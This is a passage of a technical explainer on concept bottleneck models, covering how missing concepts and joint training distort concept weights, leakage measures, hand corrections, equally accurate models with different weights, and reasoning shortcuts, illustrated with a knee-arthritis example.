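There is still no general formula for λ. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) says it is unknown how λ depends on the size of a hierarchical network, but gives an upper bound that is exact when the network has one input and one output. Hayashi and Sawada leave deep and nonlinear partial CBMs open, because nonlinear activations complicate the fibre and its singularities even in a shallow network.

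## How an incomplete concept set shifts the weights in joint training

When every unit has a label and the model can represent the truth, any positive γ leads to the same weights. But the concept loss and label loss conflict when the input contains information about the label that the named concepts don't capture. Joint training then moves each unit away from its concept so that the unit carries part of the missing information, and the weights change.

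### One finding named and one missing

Suppose severity is the sum of bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, $y = x_1 + x_2$. The two findings are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Radiologists label only the spurs, so $c = x_1$, and the bottleneck has a single unit $\hat c$ with weight a. Joint training minimizes

$$E(y-a\hat c)^2+\gamma\,E(c-\hat c)^2 .$$

Hold a fixed and find the best value of the unit for one knee. Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat c$ to zero gives

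$$\hat c=\frac{ay+\gamma c}{a^2+\gamma}=c+\frac{a\,(y-ac)}{a^2+\gamma}.$$

The unit equals the true spurs score plus a correction proportional to the error y − ac that the true score would leave in the label. This value is a linear function of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so a linear first layer can compute it. Substituting it into the loss and averaging over knees leaves a function of the weight alone:

$$L(a)=\frac{E(y-ac)^2}{1+a^2/\gamma}=\frac{(a-1)^2+1}{1+a^2/\gamma}.$$

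The numerator is the error of an ordinary regression on the true spurs score, and it is smallest at a = 1. The denominator favours larger weights, because with a large weight a small distortion of the unit is enough to correct the label. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives $a^2+(\gamma-2)a-\gamma=0$. The negative root is a maximum, and the positive root is

$$a=1+\frac{\sqrt{\gamma^2+4}-\gamma}{2}=1+\tan\!\Big(\tfrac12\arctan\tfrac{2}{\gamma}\Big).$$

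The table shows the result for several values of γ. All errors are mean squared errors, and the last column gives the label error after someone replaces the unit's value with the true spurs score.

| γ | Weight | Concept error | Label error | Label error with the true concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 0.48 | 0.001 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1.17 |
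| 10 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 2, the unit equals $0.85x_1+0.35x_2$. It still accounts for 85% of the variance in the spurs score, so it would probably pass a concept accuracy check, but its weight is 41% too large.

An ordinary regression of severity on the recorded spurs score gives a coefficient of exactly 1. Narrowing is independent of spurs, so leaving it out adds scatter around the line without changing the slope. Leaving out a finding that is correlated with spurs would also change the slope. The CBM's label layer also computes a correct regression coefficient, but it regresses severity on the distorted unit rather than the recorded score.

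For every positive γ, the weight is unique, and more data would not bring it closer to 1. As γ approaches zero, the weight approaches 2 and the unit approaches half the severity. At γ = 0, any nonzero weight fits equally well, and a tiny concept loss selects the fit whose unit is closest to the spurs score.

L(a) also appears in Deming regression, which fits a line when the explanatory variable is measured with error. In the linear model, the assumed noise in the concept labels is 1/γ. Joint training therefore adjusts for part of the missing information as if it were error in the radiologists' judgments of the spurs. This adjustment is wrong here because the labels are exact.

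### Several named concepts

With several concepts and a list of weights a, the same steps give $E(y-a\cdot c)^2/(1+\|a\|^2/\gamma)$. Let the true coefficients be β, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the concepts, and let the missing part of y be independent of them, with variance 1. At the minimum, the weights satisfy

$$\Sigma\,(a-\beta)=\frac{\ell}{\gamma}\,a ,$$

where ℓ is the minimum value of the loss.

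Suppose two named findings each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and only the first affects severity, with coefficient 1. Regression on the true findings gives the weights (1, 0). Joint training at γ = 2 gives (1.95, −0.77), so the second finding appears to protect the knee even though it has no effect on severity. With a correlation of 0.9, joint training gives weights of about (8.7, −7.6).

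Correlated findings rarely differ much, so large opposite weights on them add little to the regression error. These weights then amplify small, opposite distortions of the two units, which supply the missing information. At a correlation of 0.9, the label error falls to 0.003, although the squared errors of the two units total only 0.09.

Joint training can also put independent findings in the wrong order if their variances differ. Two findings with true coefficients of 1 and variances of 1 and 0.25 receive weights of 1.20 and 2.90 at γ = 2. If the researcher first rescales both findings to variance 1, joint training multiplies both weights by 1.37, which preserves their relative size.

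The same result holds when the first layer is nonlinear. The formula for the best $\hat c$ applies to each input separately, so a deep network that can compute these values gives the same weights. The reason the label layer cannot fully predict the label from the named concepts also doesn't matter. If severity depends on an interaction between two named findings, a linear label layer cannot express it, so joint training again favors encoding the interaction in the units.

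### Evidence from trained networks

Joint training can cause leakage, in which a unit carries label information beyond its concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models with only one of the ten clinical findings each. Under joint training, the root mean square error in the grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the finding. A label predictor given the radiologists' own scores for the same single finding had an error between 0.59 and 0.80. The best jointly trained models did as well as the standard network of Koh and colleagues, which had an error of 0.44 without any concept labels.

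Margeloiu and colleagues scored how much each attribute contributed to the predictions on the bird task and compared these scores with those of a label predictor trained on the true attributes. The coefficient of determination R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training. They concluded that the importance of individual concepts in a jointly trained model does not match their true importance.

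Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a task where the label is whether at least two of three independent numbers are positive. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, so all three matter equally. A jointly trained model with only two of the concepts predicted the label with an AUC of 0.999, while the true values of those two concepts gave 0.875. Each concept unit predicted its own concept with an AUC of at least 0.97, and the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. One of the two included concepts also appeared more important to the label than it is under the true rule.

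*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes the general conclusion that leakage makes a model uninterpretable. It argues that the claim cannot be tested as it stands, because researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability, and that leakage need not change how the label layer uses the concepts.

The evidence for the second objection comes from a bird model with 22 of the usual 112 attributes, 500 unlabelled units and a linear label layer. Espinosa Zarlenga added a third term to the joint loss, the label loss computed with the true concept values instead of the predicted ones. This model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five highest-weighted units, compared with 4.45 for two independently trained CBMs with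 different random seeds. Without the third term, the joint model shared 2.01 with the independently trained CBM.

That last figure is compatible with the earlier concern, since the original joint loss has no such term. It does not prove that the attribute weights were distorted, because unlabelled units could have taken some of the top five places. The overlap of 4.31 also counts shared units without comparing the sizes of their weights, so a weight of 1.41 instead of 1 could go unnoticed.

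The knee example supports the objection more directly. Adding δ times $E(y-ac)^2$ to the loss gives

$$\big[(a-1)^2+1\big]\Big(\frac{\gamma}{a^2+\gamma}+\delta\Big).$$

At γ = 2 and δ = 5, the factor used in the bird experiment, the best weight is 1.04 instead of 1.41. The label error is 0.42, still far below the error of 1 without leakage. The unit still carries information about narrowing, and its concept error is 0.11. A unit can therefore leak while its weight stays close to the regression coefficient, as long as the loss also includes the label layer's error on true concept values.

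### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two CBMs on images of coloured shapes, one with γ = 0.1 and the other with γ = 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and labels perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the γ = 0.1 model still predicted the labels perfectly, but the γ = 0.01 model's label accuracy fell to about 33%.

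They propose two scores based on mutual information I, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Concepts-task leakage compares what the unit and the true concept reveal about the label:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\Big).$$

Here H is entropy, the total uncertainty about a variable, and dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the knee example at γ = 2, the unit contains 1.39 bits of information about severity, whereas the true spurs score contains 0.50. The difference of 0.89 bits is leakage of this kind, but dividing it by entropy would not be meaningful because the example's variables are continuous.

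Interconcept leakage measures how much more information two units share than their true concepts do. For each pair of units, it is their mutual information divided by the geometric mean of their entropies, minus the same ratio for their true concepts. A negative difference counts as zero, as in the first score.

Parisini and colleagues average each leakage score over the concepts. To test the scores, they measured how far a model's accuracy when given the true concepts falls below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. Across eight datasets, this shortfall's correlation with concepts-task leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 (0.72 on the bird dataset), and its correlation with interconcept leakage ranged from 0.41 to 0.86.

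They then removed concepts from five datasets and trained models at three values of γ. The incomplete concept set led to more leakage in 14 of the 15 combinations. A linear label layer used for a nonlinear task had more leakage in 7 of 9 combinations. Such a mismatch may be one reason correcting the knee findings helped Koh and colleagues' linear layer less than their three-layer network.

Most of the label predictors in the study had four layers and therefore no concept weights, so the scores show that units carry additional information, but they don't measure how far a weight has moved. A model can also score near zero without relying on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary CBM and 0.002 for the ECBM architecture, each from one training run. The ECBM scores so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from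 its concepts.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Many researchers object to leakage because it makes manual corrections unreliable. In the knee example at γ = 2, replacing the unit's value with the true spurs score raises the label error from 0.29 to 1.17, because the correction removes the information about narrowing while the label layer still applies a weight learned for the distorted unit.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that several architectures designed to leak respond well to corrections, and that others do so when the third loss term is included. The paper calls leakage benign if the parts of the bottleneck that a correction doesn't change hold the label information missing from the named concepts, and the information about each concept is in the part that a correction overwrites. The paper adds that these conditions make a well-behaved label layer possible but don't guarantee one.

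The single-unit knee model cannot meet the first condition, because a correction overwrites its only unit. With the third term at δ = 5, a correction still raises its error from 0.42 to 1.00. Similarly, on a set of animal photographs with 9 of 85 attributes, ordinary jointly trained CBMs with the third term started out more accurate than an independently trained CBM but lost accuracy as the researcher corrected concepts.

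Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, limit the claim further in a 2026 follow-up, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as desired. They also trained partial CBMs on 80 sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time in random orders. With the third term, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average label loss, but in 91.2% of the sequences the loss at some point rose above its level before any correction.

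The increases were small, with an average maximum of 0.0054. When training also penalized corrections that raise the loss, this maximum fell to 0.0004 and the share of harmful sequences fell to 51.4%. Average accuracy was about 78% under all three training schemes. People usually correct only a few concepts, so the intermediate steps matter more in practice than the result after correcting all 50.

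### What each remedy does to the weight and to accuracy

In the knee example, each remedy gives up some accuracy, but the amounts differ considerably.

| Training | Weight on spurs | Label error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, γ = 2 | 1.41 | 0.29 |
| Joint, γ = 10 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Joint, γ = 2, third term with δ = 5 | 1.04 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 |

Independent training fits the label layer to recorded concepts, so leakage cannot affect the layer's weights. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest independent training may be the only scheme that makes a CBM work as intended. In their one-finding knee models, it gave errors between 0.58 and 0.79, while joint training gave errors of at most 0.50. An independently trained model's predictions can still contain leaked information, because the label layer receives continuous estimates at test time. For one finding, the model's error was 0.65, lower than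 the 0.70 obtained with the radiologists' scores.

Missing concepts may explain only part of the accuracy lost in independent training. Espinosa Zarlenga's independently trained bird model scored 47.6% with 22 attributes. Parisini and colleagues reached 83.6% on an incomplete version of the task that also kept 22 attributes, using a more flexible label predictor that received the true attribute values. Errors in predicting the attributes therefore probably account for much of the gap.

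Sequential training gives the same weight as independent training in the knee example, because the first stage can reproduce the spurs score exactly. It offers less protection when the concepts are yes-or-no and the units hold probabilities. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten fours and fives using images that contained neither digit. A second network then used the two predicted probabilities to classify each digit as odd or even, with 69% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities varied with the shape of the digit, so they helped predict whether it was odd or even although neither concept occurred in the data.

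Hard concept values restrict each unit to the values its concept can take, such as 0 and 1. Parisini and colleagues combine them with independent training and find no significant leakage by either score. Under joint training, hard values alone do not stop a unit from encoding something other than its concept. Suppose c and a missing finding u are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y = c + 2u. If the unit must also be 1 or −1 and the label layer has no intercept, copying c gives a weight of 1 and a total loss of 4, while copying u gives a weight of 2 and a total loss of 1 + 2γ. When γ is below 1.5, the total loss is therefore lower if the unit copies u, even though it then carries no information about c.

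Hard values can also reduce accuracy. In an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues with 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts, each defined by a random division of the input space, hard values predicted whether a digit was even with 78.3% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for continuous predictions of the same concepts. The hard values did well because the answers to enough arbitrary yes-or-no questions describe an image in some detail. This is not leakage by Parisini and colleagues' definition, since the true answers contain the same information, but it shows that a set of concepts can be predictive without being meaningful.

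Raising γ reduces both the distortion of the weight and the accuracy gained from leakage. For large γ in the knee example, the weight exceeds 1 by about 1/γ, and leakage lowers the label error by about 2/γ. Correcting the weight by raising γ leaves a higher label error than adding the third term does. A γ of about 25 brings the weight down to 1.04 with a label error of 0.92, while adding the third term gives the same weight with a label error of 0.42.

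In trained networks, Parisini and colleagues found that leakage decreased as γ rose but levelled off above zero, with a higher minimum for units holding logits than probabilities. Very large values of γ caused new problems. On one synthetic dataset, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% accuracy at γ = 10, 20 or 50. On the coloured shapes, leakage eventually rose again. They recommend measuring leakage over a range of γ. If no label predictor can do well even with the true concepts, they recommend collecting more concepts or concluding that the task does not suit a CBM.

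## Trained models with equal accuracy and different concept weights

Even when the data determine the concept weights uniquely, estimates from a finite sample may be poor if two concepts are closely related, because few examples show what each concept contributes alone.

### Correlated concepts in a finite sample

Suppose a researcher fits a linear label layer to n examples of recorded concepts by least squares, and the noise in the label has variance σ². The variance of the estimated weight on concept k is approximately

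$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat a_k)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s_k^2\,(1-R_k^2)} .$$

Here $s_k^2$ is the variance of concept k, and $R_k^2$ is the share of that variance that a linear function of the other concepts can predict. The regression estimates the weight only from the remaining part of concept k, whose variance is $s_k^2(1-R_k^2)$. When $R_k^2=1$, the concepts are exactly linearly dependent and this variance is zero.

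In the knee example, the true weights are 2 on bone spurs and 1 on joint-space narrowing. Suppose both findings and the noise have variance 1, and there are 100 knees.

| Correlation of spurs and narrowing | Standard error of each weight | Chance that narrowing gets the larger weight | Average added prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Practically 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 1.3% | 0.02 |
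| 0.99 | 0.71 | 24% | 0.02 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the estimated weights for the two findings are in the wrong order in about one sample in four. This doesn't make the predictions worse, because when the weight on spurs is too high, the weight on narrowing is usually too low, and the errors nearly cancel. The sum of the two weights still has a standard error of only 0.10.

Unlike exact dependence, this problem shrinks with more data. With 10,000 knees, the standard error at a correlation of 0.99 falls to 0.07. But more data help only if the researcher accepts nothing but the best-fitting model. Replacing the weights (2, 1) with (2 + t, 1 − t) adds $2(1-0.99)t^2=0.02t^2$ to the mean squared error, which is 1 for the true weights. The weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) therefore each have an error only 2% above the minimum, however large the sample. A researcher who counts a 2% difference as equal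 accuracy has to accept both models, although narrowing counts twice as much as spurs in the first and not at all in the second.

The weights (1, 2) have the same error as the true weights only as long as the correlation holds. At a hospital where the two findings were uncorrelated, the weights (1, 2) would have an error of 3, while the true weights would still have an error of 1.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about concept labels. Labelling every concept determines the concept stage, but if two concepts are strongly correlated, the label layer can use either one, whatever the true rule is.

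### Ten models within a small tolerance

The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked within this set for a collection of very different CBMs, which they call a Rashomon slice.

They measured a model's total loss as its label error rate plus its concept error rate on validation images. Their reference was the best of ten CBMs trained from different random seeds, and they accepted any model whose total loss was at most 0.03 higher. They describe this as a tolerance of about 1.5 percentage points in each kind of accuracy, although a model could also be three points worse in one and equal to the reference in the other.

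To build the slice, they trained ten CBMs together on top of one frozen image network. Each CBM had its own linear concept predictors, linear label layer and small trainable additions to the frozen network's weights. The training loss combined the worst label loss and the worst concept loss among the ten models with a penalty on the average cosine similarity between their concept predictions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first two terms kept every model accurate, and the penalty made the models' concept predictions less alike.

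Feng and colleagues then compared which concepts the models relied on. They scored each concept with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. They listed the ten most important concepts for each model within the tolerance and counted the distinct concepts across these lists. For ten models, the count can range from 10, if all the lists are the same, to 100, if no two lists share a concept.

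| Data | Different random seeds | Rashomon slice |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (AwA2) | 43 | 59 |
| Birds (CUB) | 51 | 63 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 36 | 61 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 36 | 57 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 6 | 6 |

The face models had only six concepts, so their count could not differ. For the other datasets, the right-hand column shows how much models can differ when someone deliberately searches for different ones. The middle column is more relevant to published weights because it describes ordinary retraining. On the animal photographs, 43 of the 85 attributes appeared in at least one model's top ten when only the random seed changed. Some of that variation may be trivial, since a tiny change in importance can swap the tenth and eleventh concepts.

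The similarity of the concept predictions themselves is harder to interpret. For bobcats and leopards, which the models easily confuse, it averaged 0.85 between models from different seeds and 0.16 within the slice. The slice's models may still have agreed about which attributes the animals have, because the predictions are logits and only their signs decide the yes-or-no answers. For example, the logits (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) give the same two answers but have a cosine similarity of 0.02. Part of the diversity may therefore come from the size of each unit's values, which the label layer can offset with smaller or larger weights.

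A test on tigers gives better evidence that the models work differently. Feng and colleagues chose eight attributes, including stripes, claws and orange colour, and reversed the predicted sign of five at a time. When the same five were reversed, some models in the slice lost no accuracy on tigers, and others lost up to 99.5 percentage points. Rescaling a unit and its weight in opposite directions could not produce this result, because it doesn't change the effect of a sign reversal. But an animal with five reversed attributes is unlike anything in the training photographs. The models agree on real tigers and disagree on attribute combinations missing from the data, much as the knee models with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) agree only while the correlation holds.

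The study also shows how five of the models explain the class beaver. One relies mostly on the absence of features such as stripes and flying, while another uses chewing teeth and small size as positive evidence. In these explanations, each unit's contribution to the beaver score is its weight times its value. With a softmax, the data determine only the differences between classes, so the five explanations may differ more than the models do.

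The penalty rewards unusual concept values, so it could have encouraged leakage. On the animal data, neither of the leakage scores that Parisini and colleagues proposed was higher with the penalty. Average concepts-task leakage was 0.157 in the slice and 0.184 in similar models trained without the penalty, and interconcept leakage was 0.038 compared with 0.044.

The choice among equally accurate models can also affect fairness. On the face data, the gap in equal opportunity, a measure of fairness between groups, ranged from 0.001 to 0.059 across ten models with comparable accuracy. Feng and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a user can pick the fairest model without losing accuracy. They also warn that a user could pick whichever model gives the most convenient explanation, and suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting the whole slice.

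### Concept layers without human labels

The images of everyday objects had no concept annotations, so Feng and colleagues used the Label-Free CBM procedure, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model proposes descriptive concepts for each class, and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, scores how well each concept fits each image. The concept layer learns to reproduce these scores from the features of a frozen image network, and a sparse label layer then predicts the class. VLG-CBM, which Srivastava, Yan and Weng proposed in 2024, replaces the whole-image scores with the output of an object detector, so a concept counts as present only if the detector can locate it in the image.

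High accuracy does not show that such a layer has learned its concepts. Let h be the list of d features that the frozen network computes for an image, and let a linear classifier on these features produce the class scores Wh. A CBM with a linear concept layer C, which has K rows and d columns, produces the scores ACh. If C has rank d, set

$$A=W(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad AC=W .$$

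The CBM then has the same scores as the original classifier. This works for every W, and every A gives a linear classifier on h, so the CBM can express exactly the linear classifiers on h. The argument does not depend on what the rows of C mean. If K is at least d and the entries of C are random draws from a normal distribution, C has rank d with probability 1, so a random concept layer can express the same classifiers as a perfectly trained one.

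In the knee example, the features might be spurs and narrowing, and a random layer might compute their sum and their difference. A researcher could name these units "fever" and "limping". The weights 1.5 and 0.5 would predict severity perfectly, because $1.5(x_1+x_2)+0.5(x_1-x_2)=2x_1+x_2$. Although these weights are unique, it would be meaningless to explain the prediction by saying that fever matters three times as much as limping, because the units measure neither.

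Srivastava and colleagues reported this problem in real image networks. Random concept layers came close to the accuracy of trained ones when each class could use many concepts, but fell behind when each class could use only a few. So they proposed comparing CBMs at a fixed number of nonzero weights per class, such as five.

Sparsity puts a random layer at a disadvantage because a class score is generally not a combination of only a few random units. If the d features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, five units picked at random capture on average 5/d of the variance of any class score, which is 1.3% for 384 features. The share is higher if the five units are the best from a long list, or if the features are strongly correlated, as those of trained networks often are.

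Concept units can learn the classes themselves even when the label layer is sparse. If the concept layer can learn from the labels, one unit per class can hold that class's score, and each class then needs only one nonzero weight. Good accuracy with five nonzero weights per class is evidence against a random concept layer, but it doesn't show that the units represent the concepts they are named after.

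Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, in which 100 arbitrary yes-or-no concepts also predicted digits well, had already provided similar evidence. Feng and colleagues' later results suggest that generated concept lists also allow more disagreement. Compared with different random seeds, the slice added 25 concepts to the count on everyday objects and 21 on skin lesions, where the concepts came from language models and CLIP. It added 16 on animals and 12 on birds, where people had supplied the attributes. The four datasets differ in many other ways, so these results cannot establish that the source of the concepts caused the difference.

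### Errors in the concept annotations

Annotations by people and by other networks contain errors, and even errors that a CBM handles perfectly can change its weights. Suppose an image shows clearly whether a yes-or-no concept c is 1 or 0, but the annotator records the wrong answer at random with probability q. A concept stage that minimizes the usual losses learns the probability of a recorded yes, which is

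$$\hat c=q+(1-2q)\,c .$$

As long as q is below one half, rounding $\hat c$ to 0 or 1 gives the true answer for every image. But $\hat c$ now rises by only 1 − 2q when the concept goes from absent to present. Under sequential training, the label layer compensates by dividing the true weight by 1 − 2q. With an error rate of 20%, a true weight of 1 becomes 1.67, larger than the weight on a concept with clean annotations and a true weight of 1.5. The predictions are still perfect, but the two concepts are ranked in the wrong order. Under independent training, by contrast, the errors enter the regression itself and bias its coefficients.

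This effect can be larger when the units hold logits. At an annotation error rate of 20%, the best logits are 1.39 and −1.39. If a concept's annotations are clean, its logits can keep growing in magnitude during training, so the label layer needs a smaller and smaller weight per unit of logit.

Systematic annotation errors change what a unit measures. If an automatic annotator consistently labels the sum of spurs and narrowing as "spurs", the concept stage learns that sum. With narrowing labelled correctly, the weights become (2, −1), the same weights that the change of units could produce when there were no labels. Here the data determine the weights uniquely and concept accuracy against the annotations is perfect, so only a check against better annotations could reveal the fault. Bortolotti and colleagues likewise caution that wrong annotations from models such as CLIP may pass those models'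 biases on to the CBM.

### Joint reasoning shortcuts

Without concept labels, the concept stage and the label layer can both be wrong but compensate for each other's errors, so that the predicted labels are still correct. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. They study concepts with a limited number of values, such as digits. The matrices of the linear model do not apply to these concepts, but a similar ambiguity exists.

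Let h be the function that turns the true concepts into the predicted ones, f the label layer, and f* the true rule from concepts to label. A model has the intended meaning if

$$h=\psi\circ P\qquad\text{and}\qquad f=f^*\circ P^{-1}\circ\psi^{-1},$$

where P reorders the concepts and ψ renames the values of each concept one-to-one. The label layer must undo both changes before it applies the true rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that predicts the training labels as well as possible but does not have this form. By this definition, swapping the spurs and narrowing units is not a shortcut, because someone who compares the units with annotations afterwards can swap them back.

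In the main example, the input is a pair of handwritten digits, and the model predicts whether the sum is odd. The training pairs have two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The model can fit them all by reducing each digit to 1 if it is odd or 0 if it is even, then subtracting the second value from the first.

| Pair | Sum is odd | Extracted values | Difference |
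|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Odd, odd | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Odd, even | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Even, odd (not in training) | 1 | 0, 1 | −1 |

Both stages are wrong. The concept stage merges the ten digits into two values, and renaming cannot undo this. The label layer subtracts when it should test whether a sum is odd. Neither mistake can be detected from the training data, but the model fails on every pair in the last row.

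Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model with maximum likelihood has the intended meaning under four conditions:

- The input determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- No deterministic shortcut exists, meaning one in which both stages give definite answers instead of probabilities.
- The label layer is never at least as confident about a mixture of two concept values as about both of the values themselves, if the two values lead to different predictions.

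The last condition excludes models that use uncertainty as an additional concept value. A linear label layer with a softmax can violate it when there are three or more classes. Suppose the scores for a healthy, mild and severe knee are (10, 9, −10) without definite spurs and (−10, 9, 10) with them. In each case, the top class has a probability of 0.73. If the concept unit outputs a spur probability of one half, the scores are (0, 9, 0), and mild arthritis has a probability of almost 1. The model can thus encode mild arthritis as a spur probability of one half, even when the input shows whether the knee has spurs. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that CBMs need not satisfy this condition, though they report that most of the architectures in their experiments do.

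A model can use more deterministic shortcuts when it also learns the label layer. For a version of the parity task with only a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts when the true rule is given and about 111,000 when the model must learn the rule. Most of the 111,000 differ only in how the label layer treats concept values that the concept stage never produces. Removing these duplicates leaves about 127 distinct shortcuts.

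The researchers trained CBMs on labels alone, then matched the learned concepts to the true ones as well as possible. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for perfect predictions. The researchers scored the label layer separately by feeding it the true concepts.

| Task | Label | Concepts | Label layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
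| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Classes of 3D scenes (Clevr) | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Driving decisions (BDD-OIA) | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The first task has no deterministic shortcuts, and the CBM recovered both stages, but only with a small additional training term that rewards spreading predictions over the concept values. Without that term, Bortolotti and colleagues obtained the same label score of 0.98, but only 0.74 for the concepts and 0.37 for the label layer. On the second task, another model was given the correct rule, but its concepts still scored only 0.43. Even when the label layer is known to be correct, the concept units can therefore represent something other than the intended concepts.

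In a further experiment on models with labelled concepts, the researchers trained a CBM on the three kinds of digit pairs in the example and tested it on pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. Some versions received the true digits as concept labels. Others received rule supervision, which also trained the label layer on true digits paired with the correct answer.

| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs |
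|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even with every digit labelled, the model failed on most new pairs. Its label layer has a separate set of weights for each of the 100 combinations of two digits, 25 of which never occur in training. When the concept stage recognizes the digits with certainty, the weights for those 25 combinations are always multiplied by zero during training, so the training labels don't constrain them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) also concludes, more generally, that concept supervision can produce accurate concepts without recovering the correct rule.

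On the parity task with all kinds of pairs, Bortolotti and colleagues also tried three general-purpose remedies: training the model to reconstruct its input, to spread its predictions over more concept values, and to give similar predictions for altered copies of an image. None of these improved the concept or label-layer scores beyond what concept labels achieved, although the last one kept the model from merging different digits. Even in the fully supervised model in the table, the label layer scored only 0.69 when it received the true digits of the new pairs, with large differences between random seeds.

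## Three causal effects a concept weight might describe

Suppose the data determine the weight on bone spurs, and every retraining gives the same value, 2. The statement that bone spurs raise severity by 2 could still describe the effect of changing the concept's value inside the model, the effect of changing the knee on the model's prediction, or the effect of bone spurs on the arthritis itself. These effects can differ in size and even in sign.

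The *overwriting effect* is the change in the model's output when someone replaces the value of a bottleneck unit. For example, a radiologist might notice that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur and lower the spurs score by hand, leaving the knee and the X-ray unchanged.

The *prediction effect* is the change in the model's output when the concept changes in the world and the input changes with it. For example, a surgeon removes a bone spur, the patient has a new X-ray, and the model grades the new image.

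The *label effect* is the change in the true label when the concept changes in the world. The same operation may or may not make the patient's arthritis less severe, whatever the model predicts.

For an increase of one unit in concept k and a single output, the definitions are

$$\begin{aligned}\Delta_k^{\text{over}}&=f(\hat c+e_k)-f(\hat c),\\ \Delta_k^{\text{pred}}&=E[\hat y\mid \mathrm{do}(c_k=v+1)]-E[\hat y\mid \mathrm{do}(c_k=v)],\\ \Delta_k^{\text{label}}&=E[y\mid \mathrm{do}(c_k=v+1)]-E[y\mid \mathrm{do}(c_k=v)].\end{aligned}$$

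Here $e_k$ is the list with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. The do-operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets the concept to a value instead of observing it. The prediction and label effects each have a direct version, which holds the other concepts fixed, and a total version, which lets them change in response. For example, if spurs cause narrowing, the total effect of spurs includes any effect that comes through narrowing.

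### The three effects in a linear model

If the label layer is linear and the other bottleneck values stay fixed, the overwriting effect equals the weight $a_k$ for every knee. With a softmax, this holds for the class score but not for the class probability.

The equality follows from the layer's arithmetic, so it holds for any weight, including one that training picked arbitrarily from a fibre. Without concept labels, the weights (2, 1) and (2, −1) fit the knee data equally well. Raising the second unit by 1 adds 1 to the predicted severity in one model and subtracts 1 in the other, and each result is correct for its own model. Even a random unit named "fever" has an overwriting effect. Overwriting a unit therefore cannot test whether its weight is meaningful.

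The prediction effect also depends on the concept stage. If the change in the knee alters the input by Δx on average, the output of a linear CBM changes by

$$AB\,\Delta x=\sum_j a_j\,(b_j\,\Delta x),$$

where $b_j$ is row j of B. Each term multiplies a weight by the amount that its unit moves, and every unit counts, with or without a label. The prediction effect equals $a_k$ if unit k rises by exactly 1 and the other units' contributions sum to zero.

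The model's predictions depend on A and B only through their product, so all points of a fibre give the same prediction effect when the inputs vary in every direction. The data can therefore determine how the model responds to a known change in the input even when they don't determine the weight.

The table compares the effects of one more unit of the concept, with any other finding held fixed. The first two rows use the knees from earlier examples and assume that spurs and narrowing cause severity by the amounts in those examples' equations. The third row adds numbers to Koh and colleagues' swelling example, in which swelling is only a symptom. Swelling equals severity plus independent variation with the same variance as severity, so regressing severity on swelling gives a coefficient of 0.5.

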